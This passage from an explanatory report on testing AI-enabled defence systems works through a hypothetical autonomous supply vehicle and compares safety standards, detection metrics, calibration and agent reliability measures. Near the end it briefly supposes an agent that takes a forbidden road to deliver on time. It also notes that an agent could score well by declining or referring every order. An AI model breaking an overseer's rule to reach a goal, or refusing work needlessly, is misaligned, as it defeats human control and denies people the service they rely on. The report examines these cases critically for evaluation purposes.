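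It is unclear whether the manual has changed since the department issued it. DAU's change log shows no revision of the general instruction since December 2024, but the log does not cover the manuals. The instruction also cites the AI manual as 5000.97, although the department published it as 5000.101.

### Weapons and the consequences of failure

For autonomous weapons, the department links evidence to harm more directly. DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires senior officials to review many such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. At the earlier review, the programme must have plans for testing to establish the weapon's reliability, effectiveness and suitability under realistic conditions, including enemy action. The testing must meet a standard sufficient for the potential consequences of an unintended engagement or a loss of control.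 An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or things that the commander or operator did not mean to attack.

The directive doesn't apply to the supply vehicle, which carries potatoes. But suppose the base mounted a gun on it, to fire at anyone the detector reported in a forbidden area. The detector's recall and precision might not change. But a false alarm that used to cause a needless stop could now cause someone to be shot, so the same detector would need far stronger evidence about its false alarms. The directive states this principle but doesn't specify a number of tests or a maximum error rate.

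### Fixed grades in other regimes

Other regimes give more definite instructions, and four of them are useful to compare with the software part of the American safety standard, MIL-STD-882E. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, such as the controls that shut down a chemical plant. ISO 26262 adapts the same approach to road vehicles. DO-178C describes the evidence aviation authorities generally expect for aircraft software. The fourth is draft guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published in January 2025 on AI models that support decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs.

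| Scheme | What determines the grade | Grades, strictest first | What the strictest grade requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E, software | Severity of the harm and degree of control by the software | Criticality index 1 to 5 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
| IEC 61508 | Risk reduction needed to reach a tolerable level | Safety integrity level 4 to 1 | Less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, and the most demanding methods |
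| ISO 26262 | Severity, exposure, and how easily people can avoid the harm | Automotive safety integrity level D to A, then ordinary quality management | The most demanding design, review and code-testing methods |
| DO-178C | Severity of the worst failure to which the software could contribute | Level A to E | 71 objectives, against 26 at level D and none at E |
| FDA draft | Influence of the model and consequence of a wrong decision | No fixed scale | The most detailed evidence on data, training and performance |

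(The failure rate for IEC 61508 is the one for functions in frequent or continuous use.)

All five schemes account for how bad a failure could be, but they differ in how much credit they give for other protections. MIL-STD-882E has five software control categories, from software that controls dangerous hardware with no possibility of intervention to software with no effect on safety. The FDA's "model influence" is a similar idea. In one example from the draft, a drug has a life-threatening side effect, and a model predicts which trial participants are at low risk and can go without inpatient monitoring. If the decision rests on the model alone, the model's influence is high, and so is the consequence of a mistake. If doctors also had an independent blood test, the model's influence would be lower and the FDA could reasonably expect less evidence about it.

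The FDA's framework has seven steps. The developer defines the question, defines the model's role in answering it, assesses the risk, plans how to establish the model's credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results, and decides whether the model is adequate for that role. If the evidence falls short, the developer can collect more, add controls, change the model, or give it a smaller role by bringing in other evidence. The last option is useful because it lets a designer change how much evidence the model needs. The FDA issued this framework for comment, so a final version could differ in its details.

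If the required tasks are missing or incomplete, MIL-STD-882E also requires the software's contribution to risk to be reported to the program manager as High for index 1, Serious for index 2 and Medium for index 3. Missing evidence therefore counts as a risk that somebody must accept, even if the software is perfect. This rule is sensible for learned components too, because it gives the program manager a reason to pay for the evidence.

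SAE International and its European equivalent, EUROCAE, have been writing a machine-learning counterpart to the aviation standard, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, which was still a draft in 2025. Like the Pentagon's manual, it starts with the easier case of supervised models that finish learning before they enter service.

### The supply vehicle in two of the schemes

Under MIL-STD-882E, a collision at road speed is catastrophic. If nothing else can stop the vehicle when the detector misses someone, the detector has full control and gets a criticality index of 1. Adding the independent bumper sensor moves the detector to the next control category, but the index for a catastrophic harm is still 1, so the sensor alone doesn't reduce the evidence required. If the base also limits the vehicle to walking pace, the harm falls to critical and the index becomes 2. The programme still has to analyse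 the requirements, architecture and design and do in-depth safety testing, but it no longer has to analyse the code.

ISO 26262 covers ordinary road vehicles, so a base would have to apply it by analogy. A collision at road speed could be fatal, which puts it in the highest class of severity. At two encounters an hour, the vehicle meets someone in its path on almost every run, which puts it in the highest class of exposure. If fewer than 90 per cent of people could get out of the way, it would also fall in the worst class for controllability, and the result would be level D, the strictest. If the engineers could show that at least 90 per cent would escape, the level would drop to C. If the vehicle also moved at walking pace, so that injuries were less severe, the level would be B.

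So both schemes put the detector in their top grade at road speed. Neither uses the commander's tolerance of one serious injury per 100,000 hours, because a collision is equally severe whether the commander would accept one injury in a thousand hours or one in a million. IEC 61508 does start from a tolerable rate, and it gives a much lower grade. With no credit for the backup, the function that stops the vehicle may fail dangerously once per 100,000 hours, which is at the bottom edge of level 1, the least strict of its four levels.

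The grades disagree because some measure how bad a failure would be and others measure how rare it has to be. The commander's tolerance is modest by the standards of a chemical plant. A base that quoted "level D" or "level 1" without naming the scheme would tell its supplier very little about what to deliver.

### What the grades leave out

Most of these grades determine which development activities engineers must carry out. They were designed for software in which a person wrote every rule, so another person can read the rules and look for mistakes. Such review works much less well for a learned component.

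Suppose a supplier trains two versions of the detector with the same architecture and program code, but uses better data for the second. The first misses one person in ten, and the second misses one in 2,000. A review of the requirements, architecture, design and code would give the same result for both. Code coverage would not distinguish them either. At level A, DO-178C requires tests to show that each condition in the code can independently affect the decision it belongs to. This is demanding for a program with many branches, but a typical neural network performs much the same arithmetic on every image, so a handful of photographs could exercise nearly all of its code. Both detectors could pass, even though the first would injure people 200 times as often as the second.

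Safety testing might reveal the difference, and MIL-STD-882E requires it in depth for the top three indices. But the standard's table of tasks doesn't specify a number of encounters or a maximum share of misses. A programme could complete every task and still not know whether the vehicle met the commander's limit. The failure rates in IEC 61508 don't solve the problem, because engineers apply them to random hardware faults and meet the software requirements by using the recommended methods.

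Relying on evidence of careful development makes sense for the systems that defenders of these standards had in mind. An aircraft designer, for example, may have to show that a catastrophic failure should be expected less than once in a billion flying hours. Nobody can test for that long, so careful development is the best evidence available. The supply vehicle's limit is much less extreme, and testers can count the detector's misses, so it would be odd to rely on indirect evidence alone.

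A stronger reply is that process evidence can reveal errors that don't show up in a count. Suppose the supplier's labellers are told to mark anyone behind a loaded trolley as "cargo", and the detector learns to ignore these people. If the testers follow the same instruction when labelling their own images, they will record every such miss as a correct rejection, and recall will look excellent. Testing on more images would increase confidence in the wrong figure. To find the mistake, somebody has to read the instruction or look at the labels.

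Integration causes similar trouble. A detector that is right about every image in the laboratory may receive its pictures half a second late on the vehicle. Compressing a model to fit a smaller computer can also change its answers. The Department of Defense has testers consider the effects of such compression and requires them to evaluate the model together with the rest of the system. Without a record of which version ran on which computer, nobody can be sure that the tested detector is the one on the road.

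The reply doesn't remove the original objection. The department's manual also warns that chance in the training process can produce different models from the same data. A supplier could follow the same sound procedure twice and get detectors with different miss rates. Process evidence can therefore give reasons to trust a count but can't replace it. For the supply vehicle, a reasonable demand would include both, with the process checks aimed at errors that would make the count misleading, such as bad labels, leaked test images or the wrong software version.

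The car industry has already supplemented ISO 26262, its standard for faults. A detector that fails to recognise a crouching person may have no fault in the usual sense, because it is doing exactly what its training produced. ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm from functions that work as designed but are not good enough, and ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) specifically addresses AI in road vehicles. Someone borrowing a grade from ISO 26262 for a learned detector should borrow from these standards as well.

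### Choosing tests by the risks each layer adds

In *Tailorable Risk-Informed AI Test and Evaluation Strategy (TRAITES) Framework*, Lanus, Meno and Freeman (2025) propose choosing tests by asking what the AI adds to a system that engineers otherwise know how to test. Their motivating example is cognitive electronic warfare, in which radios and radars learn to jam others or to avoid being jammed. Such systems are hard to test because they are complex, may keep learning in use, work alongside people, and operate in an environment that varies randomly.

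The proposal arranges the tests in four layers that depend on one another. With the supply vehicle filled in, they look like this:

| Layer | What is new or at risk | Example for the supply vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Existing system and its field of use | Ordinary hardware and software faults | Measure stopping distance on wet tarmac with a full load |
| Learned component | Behaviour that comes from data and is hard to inspect | Count missed people, and check the labels |
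| System integration | Interaction with other parts and with people | Time the whole sequence from camera to brake; see whether the supervisor steps in |
| Test schedule | Retraining and changes in the environment | Decide when the detector needs another test |

Lanus and colleagues want testers to keep the established methods for the lowest layer and concentrate new effort on what has changed. The methods that carry over from older systems include safety and security testing, the use of experts in the field, and statistical design of experiments. In a learned component, however, the data partly replace written requirements, so a gap in the data is a gap in the specification. The connections between the AI and other parts also give attackers new ways in. Some behaviour may appear only when the whole system runs together, and testing the parts separately would miss it.

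Within this hierarchy, the full framework would sort risks by the phase of development in which they arise, the problem, the type of learning algorithm, and how the AI interacts with the rest of the system, then match each risk with test methods and measures that reduce it. The framework's examples of algorithms include reinforcement learning and large language models, which the Pentagon's manual leaves out.

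The layers deal well with the faults described above. A code review belongs to the lowest layer, so nobody could mistake it for evidence about people the system misses. The late camera would come up under integration, and the trolley instruction under the learned component. Before paying for any trials, a base could use the table to see which rows a supplier has no evidence for.

However, TRAITES is still an early proposal. Lanus and colleagues presented it in a set of workshop slides, without results from a programme that had used it, so there is no evidence yet that it finds more faults or reduces the amount of testing. It is also more useful for choosing which kinds of test to run than for deciding how much testing to do. In the slides, the number of test points still depends on the level of test, as it does for traditional systems.

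## Measuring the performance of the learned component

The supply vehicle's detector may miss at most one encounter in 2,000. Testers need a measure that shows whether it meets this limit, but the scores machine-learning developers usually report are better suited to comparing models. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes measures of how well a model learns from measures of how safely and reliably it works where people use it. The paper reports that developers and testers relied on much the same scores, and that measures tied to the application were lacking.

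### Accuracy when the dangerous event is rare

A detector that never reports anybody looks more accurate as people become rarer. Suppose that the vehicle's camera takes ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour. The vehicle meets two people an hour, and each is in its path for three seconds, so 60 frames an hour, or one in 600, contain a person. The blind detector, which was 90 per cent accurate on the earlier counts, is now 99.83 per cent accurate. A detector that found the person in all 60 frames, but raised a false alarm on 1 per cent of the clear ones, would make about 359 errors an hour and be only 99.0 per cent accurate, so a buyer who went by accuracy would choose the blind detector.

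Requiring higher accuracy doesn't solve the problem. If the base required 99.9 per cent, the blind detector would fail on this road but pass on one with a tenth as many pedestrians, where it would be 99.98 per cent accurate. Accuracy weights each kind of error by how often it could occur, and a detector can miss a pedestrian only when one is present, which is rare.

Recall avoids this because it is calculated only over the people present. False alarms have to be measured differently, since an image has no definite number of places without a person. The safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which covers a pedestrian braking system, therefore limits false alarms to 0.1 per cent per image, or one per 1,000 images. At ten frames a second, that still permits 36 false alarms an hour, which would cause frequent needless braking if each one stopped the vehicle.

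### A missed frame and a missed encounter

Recall also depends on what counts as one chance to detect someone. Developers often count frames, but the commander's limit applies to encounters. A detector can miss one frame among 20 good ones without harming anyone. If it reports a person too late, though, that person is in danger even if it detects them in every later frame. For the supply vehicle, an encounter counts as a miss if the detector doesn't report the person early enough, or steadily enough, for the vehicle to stop.

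This definition depends on the speed, the brakes and the tracker (the software that links reports from one frame to the next). In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car has stopped ahead. The tracker loses it after nine consecutive missed frames, and five more misses lead to a crash. On those figures, the car can miss 13 frames in a row without a collision, but not 14.

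Counting by frame and counting by encounter can rank detectors differently. Suppose testers try two detectors on the same 100 encounters, each with 20 frames in which a report would come in time. The first detector misses every tenth frame, so its recall by frame is 90 per cent, but it reports every person in time. The second misses 20 of the 2,000 frames, for a recall of 99 per cent, but all 20 show the same man, so it misses one encounter in 100, which is 20 times the limit.

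Testers have to count whole encounters rather than calculate the miss rate per encounter from the miss rate per frame, because whatever hides a person in one frame will probably still hide them a tenth of a second later. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) assumes that frames are independent, so that each gives a new chance of detection equal to the recall. *The missing link* (2021) reports a miss rate of 0.052 over 1,479 single frames with a car ahead. If frames were independent, a detector with that rate would miss 14 in a row about once in a billion billion attempts, which is too rare to be believable.

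Some requirements partly account for runs of misses, which a per-frame miss rate doesn't capture. Besides a 7 per cent limit on misses within 50 metres, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* requires that in 99 per cent of sequences of five consecutive frames, the system must not miss any pedestrian in more than one frame. But a sequence lasts only half a second, and the rule doesn't limit misses in the remaining 1 per cent. Frame counts help developers look for faults, but the base should accept or reject the detector on its performance per encounter.

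### The decision threshold

A detector normally gives each frame a score, and the vehicle brakes if the score is above the decision threshold. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more people but also raises more false alarms. With the same trained network, the vehicle can therefore brake too often or too rarely, depending on the threshold. Someone has to choose that threshold, and risk tolerance affects the component mainly through this choice.

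Suppose that the score is a trustworthy probability, p, that someone is in the path. If the vehicle stops, the stop is needless with probability 1 − p and costs C_false. If it drives on, it misses a person with probability p, which costs C_miss. Stopping is cheaper on average when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, or

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If failing to detect a pedestrian is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold for stopping is 1/10,001, or about 0.0001. A threshold of 0.5 would be right only if the two errors were equally bad.

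People appear in one frame in 600, a probability of about 0.0017, so a detector that gave every frame this average would never let the vehicle move. To let it move, the detector has to establish that the path is clear by lowering the probability to a seventeenth of the average. The formula also covers only a single decision. A vehicle 60 metres away can wait for another frame, so a missed frame matters less there than at ten metres, and the threshold could reasonably be lower at shorter distances.

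The independent backup changes the costs. If it stops the vehicle in 99 of every 100 misses, the average cost of a miss falls from 10,000 to 100, and the threshold rises to about 0.01. That may not satisfy the commander. Suppose that testers try three thresholds and get these invented results:

| Threshold | Encounters missed per 10,000 | Needless stops per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 | 0.1 |
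| 0.01 | 40 | 2 |
| 0.0001 | 4 | 15 |

The limit of one in 2,000 allows five misses per 10,000 encounters, so only the lowest threshold passes, even though the limit already accounts for the backup. The cost formula and the limit lead to different thresholds because they give different weights to injury. Lowering the threshold from 0.01 to 0.0001 prevents 36 misses per 10,000 encounters. At two encounters an hour, with the backup failing in 1 miss out of 100, this prevents 0.000072 injuries an hour and causes 13 more needless stops an hour. The commander's limit therefore implies that avoiding one serious injury is worth about 180,000 needless stops, rather than the 10,000 assumed in the cost formula.

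The commander should know that the two figures conflict, though neither is obviously wrong. Until someone resolves the conflict, the limit should take priority, because the commander has accepted that level of risk and the cost ratio may be only an engineer's guess. Engineers should choose the threshold on validation data and keep the test data for measuring the misses.

### Calibration

The cost formula works only if the scores are calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the standard definition, which comes from weather forecasting: for every value t, it should rain on about a fraction t of the days when the forecast probability of rain was t. For the detector, people should be present in about one in 10,000 of the frames it scores at 0.0001.

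Suppose instead that the detector gives a large group of frames a score of 0.00005, but one in 1,000 of them contains a person. The score is below the threshold of 0.0001, so the vehicle drives on. The average loss from driving on is 0.001 × 10,000, or 10, whereas the loss from stopping is about 1. The formula is the same, but the low score makes the vehicle choose the option with ten times the average loss. If the detector's scores are too high, the vehicle stops unnecessarily.

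Expected calibration error, the usual summary of calibration, would barely reflect this fault. It sorts predictions into groups by score and averages the gap between the score and the true frequency. Here the gap is 0.00095, less than a tenth of a percentage point, although the true probability is 20 times the stated one. Testers who want to use the cost formula should check calibration close to the threshold and look at ratios as well as differences. They will need a great deal of footage, because a perfectly calibrated group of 10,000 frames scored at 0.0001 would contain only one person on average.

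A detector needs good calibration and the ability to tell a person from an empty road, which testers call discrimination. The detector that gave every frame 0.0017 was perfectly calibrated but had no discrimination. A detector can also lose its calibration when the mix of frames changes. One calibrated on footage with people in half the frames will probably give scores that are too high on a road where people appear in one frame in 600.

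If the engineers can't establish calibration, they can still choose a threshold by counting misses and needless stops, as in the table. This requires only that the model tend to score people higher than empty road. The threshold no longer follows directly from how much worse a miss is than a needless stop, but the commander's limit is on misses anyway.

### Giving partial credit for near misses

A detector that names what it sees can make many kinds of mistake, and ordinary scores treat them all alike. Lanus, Wolodkin and Freeman (2025), in *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation*, proposed giving partial credit according to a scoring tree. Their tree uses letters for its labels. With names for the supply vehicle filled in, it looks like this:

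- object
  - person
    - adult
    - child
  - thing
    - vehicle
      - lorry
      - car
    - cargo
      - crate
      - pallet
      - trolley

The simplest score uses path length. It counts the steps in the tree between the true label and the predicted one, d, and compares them with the longest route between any two labels, m:

score = (m − d) / m.

The longest route here has five steps, for example from adult up through person to object, then down through thing and cargo to trolley. If the detector calls a lorry a car, the route has two steps, up to vehicle and back down, so the score is (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6. A correct answer scores 1, and calling an adult a trolley scores 0.

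Calling a person a "thing" is also two steps and scores 0.6, the same as calling a lorry a car, although it could get the person run over. The lowest-common-ancestor score can separate these errors. Testers give each step in the tree a weight, so that the weights on every route from top to bottom add up to 1. The score is the total weight from the top down to the lowest label that covers both the true label and the system's answer. Suppose the steps from object to thing, thing to vehicle, and vehicle to lorry or car weigh 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03. A lorry called a car then scores 0.9 + 0.07 = 0.97, because the lowest label that covers both is "vehicle". A person called a thing scores 0, because only "object" covers both.

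This score is also flawed because it gives a correct answer of "thing" only 0.9. Lanus and colleagues therefore developed versions that also subtract the weights of the steps the two answers don't share, and rescale the result so that every correct answer scores 1.

They tried the scores on imaginary models that each labelled 100 examples of all 11 labels. A "cautious" model tended to answer too generally, such as calling a lorry a "vehicle". An "aggressive" model tended to be too specific, such as answering "lorry" for something the testers had labelled only as a vehicle. By design, both had an ordinary F1 of 0.18. Path length gave the cautious model 0.79 and the aggressive one 0.73. With most of the weight near the bottom of the tree, one of the rescaled scores gave the cautious model a wider lead, 0.89 to 0.74. With most of the weight near the top, the aggressive model scored slightly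 higher, 0.98 to 0.96.

So the weights determine which model scores higher, and badly chosen weights can favor the worse one. In one version with most of the weight near the bottom of the tree, a "very wrong" model that always chose a distant label scored 0.77, while the cautious model scored only 0.62. Lanus and colleagues warn testers to design their trees carefully, and they have not yet tried the method on real models. For the supply vehicle, a tree is worth building only where different labels lead to different actions. If the vehicle stops for both adults and children, confusing the two does no harm, so nearly all the weight should go on the distinction between people and objects.

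### Separate ceilings for severe errors

A more basic objection to every weighted average, including the cost formula, is that enough small improvements elsewhere can offset a disastrous error, however heavily that error is weighted. Among the imaginary models, for example, a version of the cautious model that missed one object in ten scored 0.80, while the aggressive model, which detected everything, scored 0.74. Even after Lanus and colleagues increased the penalty for missed objects, that version of the cautious model still scored higher, 0.81 to 0.76.

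The same problem could arise with the supply vehicle. Suppose the base counts 100 points against a detector for a missed encounter and 1 point for a needless stop. Over 10,000 encounters, one detector misses five people and stops needlessly 1,000 times, for 1,500 points. Another misses ten and stops needlessly 400 times, for 1,400 points. The second has the better score but misses people at twice the permitted rate.

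The best approach is to set a separate limit for each type of severe error, and to use the average only to choose among the detectors that stay within every limit. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) does this for software agents by leaving safety out of the overall score and treating it as a hard constraint, because an average can look good for a system that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1 per cent.

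A stricter option is to let a single severe error reduce the whole score to zero. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a street scene in which a detector finds five of nine objects and raises no false alarms. Its precision is 100 per cent and its recall 55.6 per cent, but its safety score is 0 because one of the objects it missed was a cyclist. That score is a useful warning about a single scene. Over a long trial it would be of little use to the base, because detectors that missed one cyclist and 50 cyclists would both score 0, whereas a ceiling on the rate of severe errors would take account of the difference.

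Ceilings have drawbacks too. Each needs its own evidence, and a system can meet a ceiling on the overall miss rate while missing one group of people far more often than others. Suppose that 2 per cent of the people the vehicle meets are children, and that the detector misses 1 in 100 of them but only 1 in 5,000 adults. The overall miss rate is about 0.0004, which is within the limit, although a child is 50 times as likely as an adult to be missed. If this difference matters to the base, it has to set a ceiling for children as well.

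### Average and worst-case performance

Nobody knows in advance where a learned component will fail, so it is impossible to set an error limit beforehand for every group and condition. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook therefore calls for separate assessments of average and worst-case performance, which may need different methods.

Learned models are brittle, meaning that they are sensitive to small changes in their input. A detector might report a woman in a brown coat in one frame and miss her in the next, though only the angle of the light has changed. Brittleness also makes failures hard to reproduce, because testers can put the woman back in the same place but can't recreate the exact pixels the camera recorded.

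To measure average performance, testers can use traditional design of experiments. They choose a spread of conditions, test at those points, and estimate what happens in between. This works well for the vehicle's brakes. If the vehicle stops in three metres at 10 km/h and in eight metres at 20 km/h, its stopping distance at 15 km/h will be between the two, because stopping distance increases smoothly with speed.

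The estimate relies on the assumptions that the response is continuous and that the variation at the tested points limits the error at points between them. Neither assumption is safe for a brittle model. The detector may find the woman at 20 and 30 metres but miss her at 25, where her coat lines up with a fence post. The guidebook warns that designed experiments tend to make such systems look more predictable than they are and to miss their worst behaviour.

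Conventional machines can also change behaviour suddenly, but engineers usually know where to expect it. An aircraft's behaviour changes abruptly near the speed of sound, so testers take extra measurements there. According to the Department of Defense, no theory predicts where such changes will occur for most learned models. Failures may be scattered through the middle of the range of operating conditions rather than lying at its edges.

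Adversarial search deliberately looks for these failures. The tester starts with a scene in which the detector only just reports the person, then slightly changes the light, the pose or the background. If a change lowers the detector's score, the tester keeps it and makes another, until the detector misses the person or time runs out. Each result determines the next test, unlike in a designed experiment whose test points are all fixed at the start. The search can take thousands of steps, so the automated tools for it assume that an adequate simulator exists.

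A search finds failures but doesn't measure how often they happen. If it turns up 100 scenes in which the detector misses someone, the miss rate in use could still be tiny, because those scenes might never occur on the base. To compare these failures with the limit, testers have to find out how common the conditions that cause them are. Suppose the detector reliably misses people who carry large white boards in low sun. If this happens in one encounter in 500, this failure alone gives a miss rate of 0.002, four times the limit. If it happens in one encounter in a million, the risk is probably acceptable.

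A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than it looks, because another tester might have found something by searching elsewhere. Formal methods can give firmer evidence, but on a narrower question. They calculate mathematically how far a trained model's output can move across all inputs within a stated range. For one photograph of a person, for example, a proof might show that no change in brightness of up to 2 per cent takes the score below the threshold, which no number of tests could establish.

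However, the proof would cover only that photograph and that kind of change. Nobody can state mathematically what all images of people have in common, so nobody can prove that the detector will find them all. The size of the network is another obstacle. The guidebook cites a tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, which is orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers.

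Testers can concentrate on conditions they already suspect, an approach between random sampling and a full search. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) describes a method that spends a fixed number of frames on partly hidden pedestrians, small figures and crowds. The detector in that experiment missed 87.3 per cent of the pedestrians in the selected frames and 95.5 per cent in a random sample. The rates differed partly because the selected frames included more in which the detector reported anybody. The paper cautions against treating the difference as a sign of robustness, and against reading its risk-based score as an estimate of general performance. The same caution applies to any test set deliberately made hard.

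Developers can train a model to reduce its largest errors, but this usually worsens its average performance. In a system that has to stop for people, a somewhat worse average may be worthwhile, particularly if the added errors are needless stops. Retraining can also unintentionally improve one kind of performance and worsen the other, so testers should reassess both for each new version.

### Language models and agents

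These measures require someone to judge whether an output was right. That is often difficult with a language model, whose advice can be partly right, harmless but useless, or correct except for one dangerous omission.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) graded medical advice by its consequences. It used 100 real cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for help. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions by how much good or harm each would do, and a model could lose marks for recommending a harmful action or leaving out a necessary one. Across 24 AI systems, the share of cases in which the advice could cause severe harm ranged from 2.9 to 24.6 per cent, and omissions made up more than 80 per cent of the severe errors.

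The study also scored a hypothetical adviser that always recommended doing nothing, and found the potential for severe harm in 37 per cent of cases. This figure is a useful baseline for the others. The adviser is the medical equivalent of the detector that never reports anybody, and it would have received a perfect score on a test that counted only harm from recommended actions.

Other tests have the opposite fault and reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores higher by guessing than by abstaining. The paper proposes stating a confidence target, t, in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more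 than 90 per cent likely to be right. This is another form of the detector's cost formula, since the penalty for a wrong answer determines how confident the model should be before it acts.

As with the detector, the rule needs calibrated confidence, and training can damage that calibration. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) attribute such damage to rewards that depend only on whether the answer is right and so don't penalise lucky guesses. They had models state a confidence with each answer and added a Brier score to the reward, penalising the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome. Both accuracy and calibration improved.

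Agents are even harder to measure, because they take a series of actions and may act differently each time. Suppose the base adds an agent that turns the supervisor's spoken orders into routes and schedules, and that it handles 90 per cent of orders correctly. If its errors are independent from run to run, it will get the same order right five times in a row only 59 per cent of the time. It will get the order right at least once in five tries 99.999 per cent of the time, and a supplier could truthfully advertise that figure. The 59 per cent figure matters more for a vehicle that has to get the order right every day.

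Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents five times on each task in two benchmarks. They measured how consistent the agents were, how well they coped with disturbances, how well their confidence matched their results, and how much harm their errors could do. Over that period the models became much more accurate but only a little more reliable. Most coped well when a software tool failed, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions, which would matter if a supervisor phrased the same order in different ways.

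Some of Rabanser and colleagues' measures need careful interpretation. An agent that fails a task five times out of five gets a perfect score for consistency of outcome, so the score means little without the success rate. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of breaking a rule and the average severity of violations. An agent that commits the gravest violation in 1 per cent of tasks scores 0.99, as does an agent that commits a minor one in 4 per cent. Reporting probability and severity separately is more informative, but a base would still want a limit on grave violations. The safety scores also depend on a language model that judges whether the agent broke a rule, and its judgments can be wrong. The benchmarks' answer keys can also contain errors. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in one benchmark, and when Rabanser and colleagues left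 those tasks out, the agents' confidence looked much better calibrated.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, call average task success the least informative measure of an agent because it hides how the agent reached its result and how bad its failures were. They want testers to examine every step. If the supervisor forbids the road past the school and the agent takes it to deliver the blood on time, a test of the outcome would record a success, but the record of the agent's actions would show a violation.

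Pan and colleagues also count an agent as successful when it recognises that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and either declines to act or asks a person. This is sensible, but an agent could get a perfect score by referring every order to the supervisor, just as a detector could get perfect recall by always keeping the vehicle stopped. Declining also isn't always safe, as the 37 per cent figure for doing nothing in medicine suggests. Testers should therefore report how often the agent declines, what happens to the blood in the meantime, and how often declining is right.

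## Measuring whether the system achieves its purpose

Even if a detector stays within its limit on missed encounters, the vehicle it guides can deliver the blood late. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the American security think tank CNAS, warns that technical measures of a system and its modules may not correlate directly with its performance in operation. The Department of Defense manual on AI-enabled systems suggests that testers map a model's capabilities to operational requirements. They can do this only if someone has first stated the operation's purpose and what would count as success.

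### Building a measure of effectiveness

The cooks would say that they need vegetables within an hour of ordering them. That is a better starting point than the supplier's description of the vehicle's purpose, which might be autonomous navigation with pedestrian avoidance. A manned truck or a soldier with a handcart could also meet the cooks' need, so the base can compare all three.

Testers then need an outcome they can count. One option is the share of deliveries that arrive within 60 minutes, which depends on which deliveries go into the total. Suppose staff order 100 deliveries in a week, the depot holds back ten because of fog, and 88 of the other 90 arrive on time. That is 98 per cent of the deliveries the vehicle attempted but only 88 per cent of those ordered, and the lower figure reflects what the kitchens experience. A time limit also treats a delivery that takes 61 minutes like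 one that takes five hours. That difference matters far more for blood than for stationery, so the base should also record the longest delays.

The outcome people care about most is often too rare to measure reliably. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested a language-model assistant in 16 Kenyan clinics. They consider deaths and hospital admissions the most meaningful measures, but simulations suggested they would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such rare events. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, and its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. The base has the same difficulty if it buys the vehicle to save lives at the clinic. It could measure on-time delivery instead, but that is a reasonable substitute only to the extent that late blood harms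 patients.

A result of 98 per cent on time also needs something to compare it with. The vehicle is an improvement if the manned trucks manage 93 per cent, but worse if they manage 99.5 per cent. This comparison shows whether the base should replace its drivers. To measure what the learned component adds, evaluators can compare the vehicle with an identical one that uses an ordinary distance sensor instead of the detector.

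Testers should randomly assign days to the vehicle or the trucks, so that the vehicle doesn't get all the dry days. Randomly assigning each delivery would give more comparisons, but the vehicle and the trucks would then share the roads and the loading bay and get in each other's way. Agweyu and colleagues had a similar problem, because a clinician who had just seen the assistant's advice might apply it to the next patient. They therefore assigned the assistant by clinician rather than by patient.

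The trial should use depot staff rather than the supplier's engineers, because the engineers know to wipe the camera before every run. It should also include rain, night deliveries and the lunchtime crowd.

### From false stops to late deliveries

Once the base has chosen an outcome, testers can work out how the detector affects it. Suppose a run takes 50 minutes, including stops for real people, and the limit is 60. Each false stop adds six minutes because the vehicle waits for the supervisor to look at the video and release it. One false stop brings the run to 56 minutes and a second brings it to 62, so a run can have at most one and still be on time.

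If false stops happen independently and at a steady average rate, the number in a run follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of λ per run, the probability of no false stops is e^(−λ) and the probability of exactly one is λ × e^(−λ), so

share of runs on time = e^(−λ) × (1 + λ).

With an average of 0.2 false stops, the share of deliveries on time is 0.82 × 1.2, or 98 per cent. With an average of 1.0, it is 0.37 × 2, or 74 per cent. If engineers improved the detector's recall by making it more sensitive, it would miss fewer people, but if the change also raised the average from 0.2 to 1.0 false stops, about one delivery in four would be late.

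The base can also work backwards from the need to a requirement, as in the road trip to Tampa. If the kitchens need 95 per cent of deliveries on time, the detector can cause no more than about 0.35 false stops per run on average. At ten frames a second, a 50-minute run has 30,000 frames, so the limit is one false stop in about 85,000 frames.

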